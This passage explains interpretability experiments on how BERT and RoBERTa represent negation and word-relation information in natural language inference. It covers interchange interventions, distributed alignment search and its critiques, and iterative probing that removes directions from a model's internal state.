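Geiger and colleagues introduced *interchange interventions* to test whether a model uses the information it encodes. Suppose the premise is "The man did not see a tree" and the hypothesis is "The man did not see an elm", which is an entailment. The researcher also runs BERT on "The man saw a pug" and "The man saw a dog", then copies the activations from one location in that run to the same location in the first. If that location encodes the direction of the edit, BERT should now treat the change from "tree" to "elm" as going from specific to general, and its answer should change to "neutral". The program predicts the answer after the swap for every pair of items.

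Testing all 36 places would have taken almost 300 million swaps. After a partial search, the researchers chose one place, the edited word of the hypothesis in layer 3, and made about 7 million swaps there, one for each pair of items in MoNLI. They looked for groups of items in which *every* swap gave the predicted answer. The largest groups they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 items.

If each swap had worked or failed like a coin toss, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10<sup>−8</sup>. This rules out pure chance but not much else, because swaps between similar sentences are likely to have similar effects. The four groups cover only 245 of MoNLI's 2,678 items (about 9%), and the largest contains only 13 of the 69 specific words. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "partially" embeds the rule, but say the true extent could be greater because they searched only one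 place fully and their method doesn't necessarily find the largest groups.

#### Searching for a better alignment

Swapping a whole list of numbers is crude if the list holds several kinds of information. The direction of the edit might also be spread across many numbers rather than stored in a few. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, addressed this with distributed alignment search. The method rotates the list to a new set of axes, swaps the values on *k* of them, and rotates back:

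*h′* = *R*<sup>−1</sup>((*I* − *D*)*Rh* + *DRg*)

Here *h* is the list from the original run, *g* is the list from the other run, *R* is the rotation, and *D* keeps the *k* chosen axes and sets the others to zero. The search adjusts *R* to make the swaps work as well as possible, without changing the model. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the program predicts.

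The search was applied to the marker in a BERT model that solved MoNLI perfectly. The table gives the scores for three possible programs, with 256 axes for the information swapped. When a program stores two kinds of information, each has its own 256 axes.

| What the program stores | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a negation, and the direction of the edit | 67% | 100% | 86% |
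| The direction of the edit | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Which word is in one of the edited positions | 88% | 96% | 88% |

Without a learned rotation, choosing the closest individual numbers gave scores of only 47% to 51%. The 100% score in layer 9 is much stronger than the earlier result with groups of items because it covers all of MoNLI. It is slightly inflated, since the published scores are the best of three runs and come from the data used to find the rotation.

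A further test suggested that BERT had stored *tree* and *elm* together, not the fact that one is more general than the other. The researchers split the part of layer 9 that had seemed to hold the direction of the edit, and found that it was almost entirely information about which two words were involved (97% to 98%). In another experiment, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The researchers tried to split the part that held whether the first pair matched, looking for the identity of its first object, and did no better than chance (about 50%). That network seems to have stored whether the objects matched rather than which objects they were.

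BERT's training may explain why it stored the words. The researchers trained it on a random sample of MoNLI, and apparently didn't keep the edited words in the training and test data separate, whereas the 2020 study did. If the same words appear in both, a model can succeed by memorising word pairs instead of working out which word is more general. BERT may also compute the relation in a later layer, since the published results split only layer 9.

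#### How much a successful swap shows

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can work even if the model doesn't normally use the information at that place. Let *u* be a direction that varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and *d* a direction that could affect the output but normally stays the same. If the two runs differ by δ along *u*, a swap along the direction halfway between them, (*u* + *d*)/√2, adds δ/2 along both *u* and *d*. The change along *d* alters the output, so it looks as if the researcher has found the feature.

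Using the same alignment search, Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in a part that contributes little to the task. They also found a direction that the model did use, and confirmed this by other means. They consider the problem less likely when researchers intervene on the main state that passes from layer to layer. The MoNLI experiment appears to have intervened on this state, so the criticism applies to it less strongly.

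In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion is too broad and would reject some plainly good explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their searches.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A rotation is a linear map, which limits what the search can find. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any program perfectly, under fairly weak assumptions. In practice, they reached a perfect score of 100% on a language task with randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. Such a score is therefore informative only if the map is simple, and choosing linear maps assumes that models store information linearly.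 The 2023 study did test its own method on random networks. Small ones scored at chance, but scores rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

### Removing polarity from a model's state

The NLI_XY dataset varies polarity and the relation between the edited words independently, as in the crossed table above. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used it to test whether models need these two kinds of information. They trained a linear probe to predict a feature from the model's last internal state and removed the directions that the probe used. They repeated both steps until new probes did no better than always predicting the most common value, then had the model answer from what was left of that state.

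The table gives the results for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and HELP.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Model accuracy before | Model accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the words | 80.6% | 40.2% | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| Polarity | 87.7% | 41.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Relation and polarity together | 64.5% | 20.5% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| The gold label itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | 79.8% | 78.2% |

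In the last row, RoBERTa still gives the correct answer 78% of the time after the gold label is removed, so its state must still contain information about the answer. The probes could no longer detect that information, but the model's own classifier could still use it. The table therefore doesn't show that RoBERTa can do without polarity or the relation between the words. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the state is so large and repetitive that removing a few directions hardly matters. The method is not always this ineffective, since a second RoBERTa model lost 16.5 points when they removed the gold label.

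They then tried the reverse, keeping only the directions they had found with the probes. Accuracy rose quickly as they added the directions for the gold label, for the two features together, or for the relation between the words. Random directions gave erratic results, and as few as three of them sometimes matched the full model, so a comparison with a single random set could be very misleading.

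The directions for polarity raised accuracy only slightly faster than random directions did. This is weak evidence against the idea that RoBERTa uses polarity, because the experiment changed only the model's last state. By then RoBERTa may already have combined polarity with the relation between the words, so it would need only the result.
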